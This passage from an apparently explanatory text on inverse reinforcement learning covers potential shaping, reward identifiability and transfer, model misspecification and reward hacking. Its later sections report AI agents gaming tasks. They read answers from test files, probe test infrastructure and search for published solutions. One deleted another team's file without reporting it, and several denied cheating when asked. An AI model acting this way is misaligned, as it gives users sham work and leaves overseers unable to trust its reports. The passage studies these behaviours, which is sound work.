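Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this addition, known as potential shaping, never changes which policies are optimal. Along a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the additions sum to

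[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so only −Φ(s₀) remains. Every policy's return from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same. This doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so it holds in every environment.

Conversely, any other addition F to the reward changes the best policy in some environment. To see why, let z be a state where the agent can remain forever. Adding a constant to every reward is a case of potential shaping, so we can assume that F(z, z) = 0. Let Φ(s) = −F(s, z). If F is not a shaping term for this potential, then F(x, y) differs from γΦ(y) − Φ(x) for some pair of states x and y.

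Build an environment where the agent in x can go to z directly or by way of y. The direct route adds −Φ(x) to the return, and the detour adds F(x, y) − γΦ(y). These amounts differ, so the addition favours one of the routes. If the original reward slightly favours the other route, the addition reverses the agent's choice. (If F also depends on the action, two actions with the same destination already give a counterexample.)

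For example, a designer who wants an agent to find B quickly might add a reward of 2 for each entry into B. Starting from A, going to B and staying there is then worth 2 + 9 = 11, but walking back and forth forever is worth about 15.3. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known "bugs" in shaping to added rewards like this. Shaping with a potential of 0 for A and 2.22 for B also adds 2 for entering B, but it subtracts 2.22 for leaving B and 0.22 for each step spent staying in B. The two policies are then worth 9 and 4.7, the same as without shaping.

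### Swapping the buttons

An observer cannot distinguish a reward from its shaped versions by watching an optimal agent. All of these versions lead to the same optimal policies in every environment, but the shaping term depends on the next state. An observer may instead record one reward for each action, and that record may lead to the wrong policy in an environment where the same actions lead to different states.

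Shape the two-room reward with the potential (9, 10), which are the optimal values of A and B:

| Room | Button | Next room | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Switch | B | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 |
| A | Stay | A | 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 9 = −0.9 |
| B | Stay | B | 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0 |
| B | Switch | A | 1 + 0.9 × 9 − 10 = −0.9 |

The shaped reward is 0 for the observed action and −0.9 for the other, so it only restates the policy. If the observer recorded this reward by room and button, and the buttons' effects are then swapped, an agent with this reward behaves exactly like the one that kept its old policy. Starting in A, it stays there and earns 0 when it could have earned 9.

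A reward recorded by destination would still have been correct after the swap. But in the original rooms each button always led to the same place, so the behaviour gave the observer no reason to record the reward by destination rather than by button.

### What a maximum entropy policy determines

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly what remains open when the agent follows the maximum entropy model. With a temperature of 1, the model gives ln π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Replacing Q by the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and rearranging, gives

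R(s, a) = ln π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The observer knows π, P and γ, but not V. Cao and colleagues prove that V can be any function, and that each choice of V gives exactly one reward that produces the observed policy. With N states and k actions, there are Nk unknown rewards. The policy supplies only N(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to one, so N remain free. The terms with V are a shaping term with potential −V, averaged over next states. Every reward that produces the policy is therefore ln π plus potential shaping.

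Different rewards can perfectly explain the behaviour of the agent that picks B 90 per cent of the time in both rooms. If V is 0 everywhere, the reward is −0.11 for going to B and −2.30 for going to A, whichever room the agent is in. If V is 0 in A and 2.44 in B, the reward is −2.30 for any action in A and 0.14 for any action in B. This second reward depends only on the room, and the gap between its two values is the 2.44 from the previous section.

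Rewards that explain the same behaviour can transfer very differently to new environments. An agent whose reward is ln π follows π in every environment, whatever effects its actions have, because every state then has a value of zero and the future doesn't affect its choices. Copying a policy is therefore the same as choosing ln π from the rewards that explain the behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning improves on copying only if it chooses a reward that transfers better.

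The behaviour of an agent that never makes mistakes leaves even more of the reward undetermined. Cao and colleagues note that potential shaping does not account for all the rewards that fit such an agent's policy, which is why Ng and Russell's theorem left a half-plane of possible rewards in the two-room world.

### A second environment

An observer who sees the same agent in a second environment can write the formula again, with new dynamics and a new unknown value function. If the reward is the same in both environments, the two right-hand sides must be equal for every state and action. This gives Nk equations in 2N unknowns. Cao and colleagues prove that if the environments differ enough, either no reward fits both policies or the data determine the reward up to a constant. If no reward fits, the observer learns that the agent's reward changed or that the model of the agent is wrong.

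In the two-room world, swapping the buttons is enough to distinguish an agent that cares about rooms from one that cares about buttons. The first presses the other button and still ends up in B 90 per cent of the time, while the second presses the buttons as before and ends up in A.

A second discount factor also distinguishes the two agents. If γ falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the agent whose reward depends on the room picks B only 77 per cent of the time, because the reward there comes one step later and now counts for less, while the agent whose reward is ln π behaves as before.

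A deadline can have the same effect. With one move left, an agent that gets no reward for its final state considers only the immediate reward of each action. With two moves left, it also considers the reward available in the next room. An observer can use this change in behaviour to separate immediate from future reward, and in the two-room world a horizon of two moves is enough to determine the reward up to a constant. Cao and colleagues give general conditions for this when the observer knows the reward for the final state.

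These results assume that the observer knows the policies exactly. In the two-room world, to estimate the difference in value between the rooms from two discount factors, the observer divides by the difference between the factors. An error of 0.01 in the logarithm of one observed probability can shift the estimate by about 0.01 if the factors are 0.9 and 0.5, but by about 0.9 if they are 0.9 and 0.89. The true difference in value is 2.44, so the second pair is nearly useless in practice, even though it identifies the reward in theory.

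Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this problem in general. They show that conditions that guarantee transfer when the observer knows the experts' policies exactly are not sufficient with a finite number of demonstrations. Transfer then depends on how much the environments differ, which they measure by the angles between the sets of reward changes that behaviour in each environment cannot reveal. If the angles are small, the second environment adds little information about the reward.

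The observer also has to know the discount factors. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) considers experts who share a reward but differ in dynamics or discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) shows that if the observer assumes the wrong discount factors, the true reward may not be among those that reproduce the policies. For example, an agent with a discount factor of 0.5 that picks B 90 per cent of the time has a reward gap of 4.39 between the rooms. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward that depends only on the room calculates a gap of 2.44.

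### Many tasks, one person

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) lets the observer vary the task as well as the environment. A person has a fixed private reward for each state, reflecting concerns such as courtesy to pedestrians, and each task adds a public reward, such as a bonus for parking. The person always acts optimally for the sum of the two. Because the public reward can be any size, two private rewards lead to the same behaviour in all tasks only if they differ by a constant.

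An observer who may choose the tasks can find the private reward by binary search. In the two-room world, suppose the observer knows only that B is worth between 0 and 5 more than A. A penalty of 2.5 for each step in B keeps the agent away, so the difference is less than 2.5. A penalty of 1.25 also keeps it away, penalties of 0.63 and 0.94 do not, and a penalty of 1.09 does. After these five tasks, the observer knows that the difference is between 0.94 and 1.09.

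An optimal agent's ordinary behaviour cannot reveal this number, because that behaviour stays the same if all rewards double. The charges provide the missing unit of measurement. Cao and colleagues point out that if the observer can change only the environment, the scale of a perfectly optimal agent's reward remains unknown.

Amin and colleagues run this search for all states at once. In their environment, the person can either stay in a state forever or leave for a reference state that is worth 0. If private rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven tasks are enough to find all of them to within 0.01, however many states there are.

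An apprentice usually cannot choose its tasks. In a second version of the problem, the tasks arrive in any order, and the person demonstrates the right behaviour only when the apprentice's policy falls short by more than ε per step on average. The apprentice keeps an ellipsoid that contains all private rewards still possible, and acts on the one at its centre. Each correction rules out that centre and about half of the ellipsoid, and the apprentice encloses the rest in a smaller one. The total number of mistakes is at most

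2d(d + 1) ln(4√d / ε)

where d is one less than the number of states. For three states and ε = 0.1, that makes 48 mistakes over any number of tasks. No method can avoid a number of mistakes proportional to d ln(1/ε) in the worst case.

This guarantee does not require the apprentice to identify the reward. If the same task comes up every day, the apprentice learns nothing more after the first demonstration and doesn't need to. If a new task depends on a part of the reward it hasn't learned, it may make a mistake, and it can then learn about that part from the correction. This arrangement suits an apprentice better than someone trying to infer the reward in secret, because it depends on a person who notices mistakes and is willing to correct them.

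### Which ambiguities matter

An ambiguity is harmless if all the rewards that fit the data give the same answer to the question at hand. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use this test to compare sources of data, assuming an unlimited amount of each:

| What the observer has | What remains open |
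|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |
| A maximum entropy policy | Potential shaping |
| Recorded trajectories from that policy | Potential shaping, and rewards the agent can never reach |
| Exact returns of whole trajectories | Shaping with zero potential at the start, and rewards the agent can never reach |
| Noisy comparisons between pieces of trajectory | Rewards for steps that cannot happen |

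The last row describes a person who tries to choose the better of two pieces of behaviour but makes more mistakes when they are close in value. As in the maximum entropy model, the frequency of mistakes reveals how large each difference in value is. Comparisons without mistakes reveal only the order. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water may or may not prefer coffee to a coin toss between tea and water.

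Almost every source, including the weakest in the table, is good enough for finding an optimal policy in the environment that produced the data. Perfect comparisons are an exception when actions have random outcomes, because the agent must then choose between probability distributions over outcomes.

The guarantee can disappear entirely in a different environment. Skalse and colleagues let the reward depend on the next state as well as the state and action, as potential shaping does. A policy then depends only on each action's average reward, so an observer can't tell how the reward is divided among the possible outcomes.

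Suppose switching in A fails one time in ten. A reward of −100 for arriving in B and 900 for failing to leave A averages 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 900 = 0, so it fits the behaviour as well as a reward of 0 for both outcomes. If the floor becomes slightly more slippery, so that switching fails two times in ten, the average rises to 100. Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen wherever the transition probabilities change. For any set of average rewards in the new environment, some reward that fits the old behaviour produces them. The result does not apply to rewards that depend only on the state and action, but the swapped buttons show that these can also fail to transfer.

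### Rewards that depend on the state alone

If the ambiguity comes from giving the reward too many inputs, one remedy is to remove some. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) restrict the reward to the current state. They prove that any state-only reward that reproduces a maximum entropy policy in one environment is correct under any dynamics, provided that the true reward also depends only on the state and the environment meets a condition on how its states connect.

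This is because the recovered and true rewards can differ only by a shaping term. If neither reward depends on the action, the shaping term cannot either, so the potential must be equal in all the states the agent could reach next from any given state. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both from some state in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. If all states are linked, the potential is the same everywhere and the two rewards differ only by a constant. In the two-room world, the agent can reach both A and B from A in one step, so the rooms are linked.

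The condition can fail in ordinary environments. For example, a commuter might choose one of two offices every morning and always return home in the evening. The rewards are 0 at home, 1 at the first office and 2 at the second, and γ is 0.9. The offices are linked to each other but not to home. Adding 9 to the reward at home and subtracting 10 at each office leaves the discounted return from home unchanged, because the loss on the next step is discounted to 9. An observer may therefore recover rewards of 9, −9 and −8. If the employer then allows working from home, an apprentice with the recovered rewards always stays there. Under the true rewards, its return is 0, whereas commuting to the second office would earn about 9.5.

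Cao and colleagues add that linked states are not enough if the agent has too little control. If there is only one action and it moves the agent at random, all states may be linked, yet watching the agent reveals nothing about its reward. They prove that having linked states is necessary and sufficient if every action has only one possible outcome in a given state, or if each state offers as many sufficiently different actions as it has possible next states.

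They also give a test of whether a reward that depends only on the state could explain the policy. In the two-room world, such a reward would make the agent choose B equally often from both rooms. If the agent goes from A to B 80 per cent of the time but stays in B 95 per cent of the time, no such reward fits, perhaps because walking takes effort. If the agent never makes mistakes, the guarantee fails even for linked states. In the corridor of three rooms, a reward for each room still led to the wrong choice when someone locked the east door.

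Fu and colleagues' method, adversarial IRL, resembles generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), but its network has a particular form. It estimates the probability that a step came from the expert as

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)), where f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here π is the apprentice's policy, and g and h are two learned functions. Splitting f into g and h lets h account for the shaping. Otherwise f would converge to the logarithm of the expert's policy, a reward that only restates the expert's behaviour. In a deterministic environment where the true reward depends only on the state, g converges to that reward plus a constant, and h converges to the value function plus a constant.

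Fu and colleagues tested their method in a random environment with 16 states and 4 actions. With a reward that depended only on the state, the method recovered the true reward, and the recovered reward led to optimal behaviour under new transition probabilities. When they let the reward depend on the action as well, the resulting policy in the new environment was only slightly better than acting at random.

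In a harder test, they trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to run forwards, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. An ant trained on the recovered reward learned to turn and crawl on its hind legs. The comparison methods were GAIL and an earlier adversarial method that recovers a reward by judging whole trajectories:

| What the disabled ant received | Score |
|---|---|
| Policy copied by GAIL | −58.8 |
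| Reward from the earlier adversarial method | −43.4 |
| Reward from adversarial IRL | 130.3 |
| True reward | 315.5 |

Only the reward from adversarial IRL transferred, and agents trained on it earned about 40 per cent of what agents trained on the true reward did. Preventing the reward from depending on the action also lowers the score when nothing changes between training and testing. On the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, adversarial IRL scored 892 with this restriction and 1,840 without it. GAIL scored 1,643 and the expert 1,811.

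### Rewards that are hard to learn from

A recovered reward can have the right optimum and still be of little use in a new setting. In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave several maximum entropy methods four demonstrations of a point moving to the centre of a square. The recovered rewards were high along the four demonstrated paths, which formed an X, and low everywhere else. They gave a learner starting from new places almost no guidance. With the reward from adversarial IRL, the learner ended at an average squared distance of 0.53 from the goal after 5 million training steps, but 0.08 after 15 million.

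BC-IRL changes the reward so that a policy trained on it matches the expert's actions more closely. The learner explores during this training, so the reward has to guide it in places the expert never visited. The learned reward rises towards the centre from all sides. With this reward, the squared distance was 0.04 within 5 million steps.

Szot and colleagues also compared carrying over a reward with carrying over a policy. A robot arm learned to reach for targets inside a 20-centimetre cube from 100 demonstrations. They then enlarged the cube to 25, 40 and 55 centimetres:

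| What the robot received | 25 cm | 40 cm | 55 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward from BC-IRL | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| Policy from BC-IRL | 94% | 70% | 48% |
| Reward from adversarial IRL | 96% | 94% | 34% |
| Policy from adversarial IRL | 89% | 57% | 38% |
| Policy from GAIL | 88% | 58% | 37% |
| Policy from copying actions directly | 86% | 56% | 35% |

In the largest cube, the reward from adversarial IRL did slightly worse than the policy from the same method. The reward from BC-IRL did far better than any policy, but, as in the rewired rooms, only the robots that received a reward could train in the new setting. This is an advantage of rewards for a buyer who can afford the training, but it doesn't show that a reward contains more information about the task than a policy does.

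### Choosing where to watch

If one environment reveals too little, the observer needs to decide which others to use. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) aim to choose them so that fewer demonstrations are needed. They assume that a laboratory can change an object's weight or friction more cheaply than it can hire a skilled operator.

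The learner first uses demonstrations from each available environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then calculates, for each environment, how strongly the expert's behaviour would respond to changes in the most uncertain parts of that estimate, and chooses the environment with the largest response for the next demonstration. If the expert follows a maximum entropy policy and the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the largest loss in any available environment shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of environments.

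For an environment outside the set, the guarantee has an extra term that more demonstrations cannot reduce. This term covers the parts of the reward that matter in the new environment but don't affect behaviour in any of the available ones. If C is sealed in every available environment, its reward is included in this term.

In one experiment, the learner could choose among 100 mazes with randomly placed walls. A version that skipped the first round of watching did as well with 20 demonstrations as a learner that took the mazes in turn did with 100. The version that chose its mazes often picked ones where walls blocked every goal. An expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that all the squares it can reach have the same reward.

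Another experiment used sets of ten random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. After 100 demonstrations, Villin and colleagues tested each method in 1,000 new environments and recorded its largest loss of return. In one kind of set, all the environments differed from each other to a similar degree, and in the other the differences were uneven:

| Method | Loss × 100, similar differences | Loss × 100, uneven differences |
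|---|---|---|
| Reward, environments chosen by the learner | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Reward, environments in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Reward, one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Copied policy, one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| Robust policy, many environments | 4.9 | 24.5 |

With demonstrations from a single environment, the copied policy transferred better than the recovered reward in both cases. The reward transferred better only when the learner had seen the expert in several environments. A policy trained to handle many environments did almost as well as the best rewards when the differences were similar, but no better than the single-environment reward when they were uneven.

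## Errors in the model of the agent and in the reward

Every method so far assumes that the observer knows how the agent turns its reward into behaviour. Ng and Russell's agent always takes a best action, and the maximum entropy agent makes mistakes at a rate that depends on how much reward each one loses. People don't fit either model exactly, because they forget things, act on habit and misjudge probabilities, often in the same direction every time.

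A small error in an observer's model of the agent can lead to a large error in the reward the observer recovers, and a small error in the reward an agent receives can lead it to do something far from the intended task. The reward function is therefore not, in general, a robust definition of a task.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the link between reward and behaviour a planner. A planner is a function that takes a reward and returns a policy, so it contains all of the agent's rationality and all of its biases. To explain a policy, the observer needs a planner p and a reward R such that p(R) is that policy. In the two-room world, all of these pairs explain why the agent goes to B and stays there:

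| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Maximises the return | 0 in A, 1 in B |
| Minimises the return | 0 in A, −1 in B |
| Goes to B whatever the reward is | 0 everywhere |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each observed action, 0 for any other |

The second row describes a fully anti-rational agent, one that always does the worst possible thing by its own reward. Under that reward, going to B and staying there is worth −9 from A and −10 from B, the lowest returns available, so the agent behaves exactly like one that wants to be in B and acts sensibly. But an apprentice that believes the second row and tries to serve the agent's wishes competently will stay in A. It then earns 0 under the true reward, when it could have earned 9.

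In fact any reward can explain any policy, because a planner may ignore the reward altogether, as in the third row.

Watching the agent in more environments does not solve this problem. If someone swaps the buttons, the first two agents in the table both press the other button and end up in B again. Charging the agent for time spent in B, as Amin and colleagues proposed, helps only if the observer assumes that the agent prefers to keep its money. An anti-rational agent that dislikes both B and money responds to every charge just as a rational agent that likes both does.

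An apprentice that cannot tell a reward from its opposite may lose a great deal. For any policy, the loss under R (how far its return falls short of the best) and the loss under −R add up to the gap between the best and worst returns under R, so at least one of the losses is half the gap or more. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem of this kind by Tom Everitt and colleagues. In the two-room world, suppose one room gives 1 and the other −1, and the apprentice doesn't know which is which. Starting in A, it minimizes its worst-case loss by spending 5.5 of its 10 units of discounted time in A and 4.5 in B. It then loses 9 either way, out of a possible 18.

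### Why the simplest explanation is not the right one

Scientists usually prefer the simplest of the explanations that fit equally well. Ng and Russell's penalty on large rewards is one version of this rule, but they fixed the planner in advance and applied the rule only to the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann apply it to the planner and the reward together, and measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of both.

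Running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so no planner-reward pair that fits the policy can be much shorter than the policy's own shortest description. The last two rows of the table come close to that minimum, because a line or two of code turns a program for the policy into a planner that ignores its input, or into a reward that gives 1 for the policy's own actions. The anti-rational version of any explanation needs only two extra minus signs, so simplicity cannot distinguish a reward from its negative.

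The explanation that people would accept is probably longer, because it has to include the size of each bias. In an anchoring experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Separating what these people wanted from their mistakes requires the size of the effect for both goods, and of every other bias. These sizes can't be found from behaviour alone, since people from different cultures disagree about which choices are mistakes, and even the same person judges them differently on different occasions.

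This last step is a conjecture that Armstrong and Mindermann support with qualitative arguments. The result about opposite rewards doesn't depend on the conjecture, but it does assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the correct explanation is a single character. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't fix the problem with preferring simple explanations. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the strange pairs in the table, but it would allow others that divide the complexity differently.

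### Assumptions about the agent

People nevertheless judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", their term for beliefs about what counts as sensible behaviour that can't be derived from observation alone. They hope that a few weak assumptions, combined with data, will be enough.

One possible assumption is that agents get more of what they want than they would by acting at random. In the two-room world, this excludes the anti-rational agent, whose return from A is −9, while random moves would give it −4.5. It also excludes the agent with no preferences, which gets 0 whatever it does. It doesn't exclude the copying reward, because the agent gets 10 under it and random moves would get 5. So this assumption rules out the absurd explanations but leaves the ambiguity that already existed for rational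 agents.

The agent's decision process is another source of information about its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a strong hand who calls her opponent's bet. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident manner that his hand is better. The two rewards are exact opposites. An observer who could see whether her decision procedure estimates her chances from the cards or from her opponent's manner could tell which reward she has, provided that the observer had correctly understood what each part of the procedure represents.

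The observer can also try to learn the biases from data. The observer can fit a planner to a person's behaviour in tasks whose rewards are known, then use it to infer the unknown reward in a new task. This assumes that the person has the same biases in the new task as in the earlier ones. Rohin Shah and colleagues tested a two-step method in 2019. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that they found significant practical difficulties with it.

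A more common approach is to build a known bias, such as hyperbolic discounting, into the model. Most IRL methods use a constant discount factor, but psychologists have found that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. In a simple version, a reward r that arrives after t steps is worth r/(1 + t) now.

Suppose someone divides the value of a reward by one plus the number of steps until it arrives, and can have either a reward of 5 or a reward of 8 one step later. When the smaller reward is available immediately, the person compares 5 with 8/2 = 4 and takes the 5. Ten steps in advance, the person compares 5/11 ≈ 0.45 with 8/12 ≈ 0.67 and plans to take the 8. Many people similarly plan to work in the evening and then watch television instead.

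A person with a fixed γ would prefer the same reward at any distance, so no pair of rewards explains both choices. A maximum entropy observer must treat one of the choices as a random mistake, even if the person makes both every day. With γ at 0.9 and equal numbers of each choice, it treats the advance plan as the mistake, because rewards ten steps away are discounted so much that choosing the wrong one loses little value. It therefore infers that the person really prefers the smaller, earlier reward. More data makes the observer more confident in this conclusion.

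Owain Evans and colleagues developed methods that infer preferences and biases of this kind together. Chan and colleagues tried many models from psychology in 2021 and, according to Skalse and Abate, confirmed that the wrong model of a person's choices can cause large errors in the inferred reward and that a more accurate model reduces them.

### How much error the inference tolerates

No model of human choice will ever be exact, so we need to know how close a model has to be. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a model robust to an error if an observer who relies on the model is still certain to infer an acceptable reward from the exact policy of an agent that departs from the model in that way. They consider two standards for "acceptable". The weaker requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and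 the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

| The observer assumes that the agent | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| is always optimal | None | No guarantee even without errors |
| follows Ramachandran and Amir's action model | Any, if the best actions are still the most probable | A wrong temperature |
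| follows the maximum entropy model | Some, but they have no simple description | A wrong temperature |

An observer who uses the action model can therefore be quite wrong about how often the agent makes mistakes and still infer a reward with the right optimal policies, as long as the agent takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often. A wrong temperature is harmless in both noisy models because it only rescales the reward. For example, doubling the temperature changed the gap between the two rooms from 2.44 to 4.88.

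All three models fail if the observer has the wrong discount factor or the wrong dynamics. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that even arbitrarily small errors in these can lead to large errors in the result. In 2022 they had expected that small errors would "presumably" lead to small errors in the result.

The trouble with the discount factor comes from potential shaping, which leaves the optimal policies unchanged only if it uses the agent's own γ. Suppose the agent in the two-room world has a discount factor of 0.9, but the observer assumes 0.89. The observer can add shaping with a potential of 1,000 for B and 0 for A to the true reward, and it will fit the behaviour just as well:

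| Move | True reward | Reward that fits if γ is 0.89 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 |
| Go from A to B | 0 | 890 |
| Stay in B | 1 | −109 |
| Go from B to A | 1 | −999 |

With γ at 0.89, going from A to B and staying there is worth 8.1 under the new reward, so it is better than staying in A. With γ at 0.9, it is worth −91, and the best policy is to go to A and stay there. The shaping terms no longer cancel, and they leave a penalty of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 for every arrival in B and every further step there, which is much larger than the true reward of 1.

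A small error in the dynamics can have the same effect. On the slippery floor, a reward that averaged 0 when switching failed 10% of the time averaged 100 when switching failed 20% of the time. With rewards ten times as large, an error of one percentage point in the failure rate is enough, and the best policy is then to keep going back to A for another try.

Skalse and Abate measure such errors with their own distance between rewards, because the ordinary distance would be misleading. For example, (0, 0.001) and (0, −0.001) are very close together but rank all policies in opposite orders. Their measure first replaces each reward with the smallest one that differs from it only by shaping or by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action. It then scales both rewards to length 1 and takes half the distance between them. The result is between 0 and 1, where 0 means that the two rewards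 rank all policies alike and 0.5 means that they are almost unrelated. Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer's discount factor or dynamics are wrong by any amount, no bound below 0.5 holds in any environment where actions make a difference.

They also prove that a tiny error in the observed policy can reverse the inferred reward. In the maximum entropy model, an agent that prefers B by 0.01 picks it 50.2 per cent of the time, and one that prefers A by 0.01 picks B 49.8 per cent of the time, so a slight miscount can lead an observer to infer the wrong preference. But for an agent that picks B 90 per cent of the time, miscounting by one percentage point only moves the estimated gap from 2.44 to 2.32 or 2.57.

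These results describe the worst case. An observer who prefers small rewards would not choose a reward with entries of 890 and −999. If the reward may depend only on the room, a wrong discount factor changes the size of the gap in the two-room world but not its direction. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, but the restricted set must still contain the true reward, and someone observing people can seldom be sure that it does. Estimates of how fast people discount the future also vary widely, so an error of 0.01 would be unusually small.

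Copying a policy does not require knowing the discount factor, the dynamics or how the agent chooses. In an unchanged environment, copying is therefore more robust than inferring the reward, and a small error in the copy causes only a small loss. An inferred reward may still be useful when the environment changes, but inferring it relies on the assumptions that these theorems show to be fragile.

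### Optimising a slightly wrong reward

A reward can be wrong because an observer inferred it badly or because a designer wrote it badly. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that never finished the course because it found that it could score more by crashing around in circles. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gave the first formal definition of this problem. Reward hacking occurs when optimising a proxy, an imperfect stand-in for the true reward, leads to poor performance on the true reward. A proxy is unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return.

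For example, add a room C to the two-room world and let the agent go from any room to any other in one step. The designer wants the agent to be in B, and pays it according to a sensor that gives a false reading in C:

| Room | True reward | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1.1 |

An agent that starts in A and has explored only A and B improves both its proxy return and its true return as it learns. When it goes to B and stays there, both returns are 9. If it then discovers C, moves there and stays, its proxy return rises to 9.9 but its true return falls to 0, so exploring more thoroughly leaves it with a lower true return than an agent that never tries C.

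Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent may choose any policy, including ones that randomise over actions, a proxy can be unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. This is because both returns are weighted sums of the same discounted visits. If the weights point in different directions, some small change in the visits raises one sum and lowers the other, and an agent that can randomise can make that change. Non-trivial unhackable proxies do exist when the agent has only a finite set of policies.

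This definition counts any loss, however small. If a proxy is within ε of the true reward at every step, its estimate of any policy's return is off by at most ε/(1 − γ), so an agent that optimises the proxy loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ). If γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01, the loss is at most 0.2. In this sense a reward function is robust to small errors, but not to a large error in one state, even a state that seems unimportant, because a good optimiser will find that state and stay there.

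*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition of reward hacking that ignores small losses. It uses a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Reward hacking means optimising the proxy and getting less true reward than the base policy does. Suppose the base policy in the three rooms chooses between A and B at random at every step. It never enters C, so the proxy looks perfect. Its true return is 4.5, while the optimised policy gets 0.

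Rewards inferred from behaviour are likely to have errors of this kind, because the observer learns little about places that a competent agent avoids. An agent that optimises the inferred reward may go to one of these places if its estimated reward is too high.

### How often AI agents game their tasks

Today's AI agents often take such shortcuts, but the rate varies widely between models. The security company Gray Swan tests how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks and publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In December 2026 the figures included 0.8 per cent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1 per cent for its GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 per cent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The older Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 per cent (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

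The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and each agent tries every variant five times. Faisal describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. The request to free up space was a proxy for what the user wanted, and the agent satisfied only the proxy. Gray Swan also counts it as cheating when an agent tampers with the scoring or crosses a boundary it should respect, so its definition of cheating is broader than the formal definition of reward hacking.

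In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) measured the gap between a proxy and the real goal by giving 23 cybersecurity tasks to 22 models and checking every run. The models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks on average, but solved only 26.1 per cent without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answers from the test's own files. Strict instructions with a list of forbidden behaviours reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. However, they increased it in four models, and the remaining cheating relied less on web searches and more on probing the test's infrastructure. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all five models it examined on cyber tasks, and that most of them denied it when asked.

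Agents also pick up cheating from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent of agents cheated.

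These rates come from different tasks and use different definitions, so they cannot be combined into a single estimate. The low rates for some models suggest that developers can do a lot to prevent cheating. But an agent may rarely cheat on tests because it has learned what the user wants or because it has learned what testers look for, and the score alone does not show which.

### Policies that come from training

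So far the agent has worked out its policy from its reward, as value iteration does. Most modern agents are neural networks, and they acquire their policies differently. In policy-gradient training, the network tries an action, and the algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters θ by

Δθ = η G ∇ ln π(a | s)

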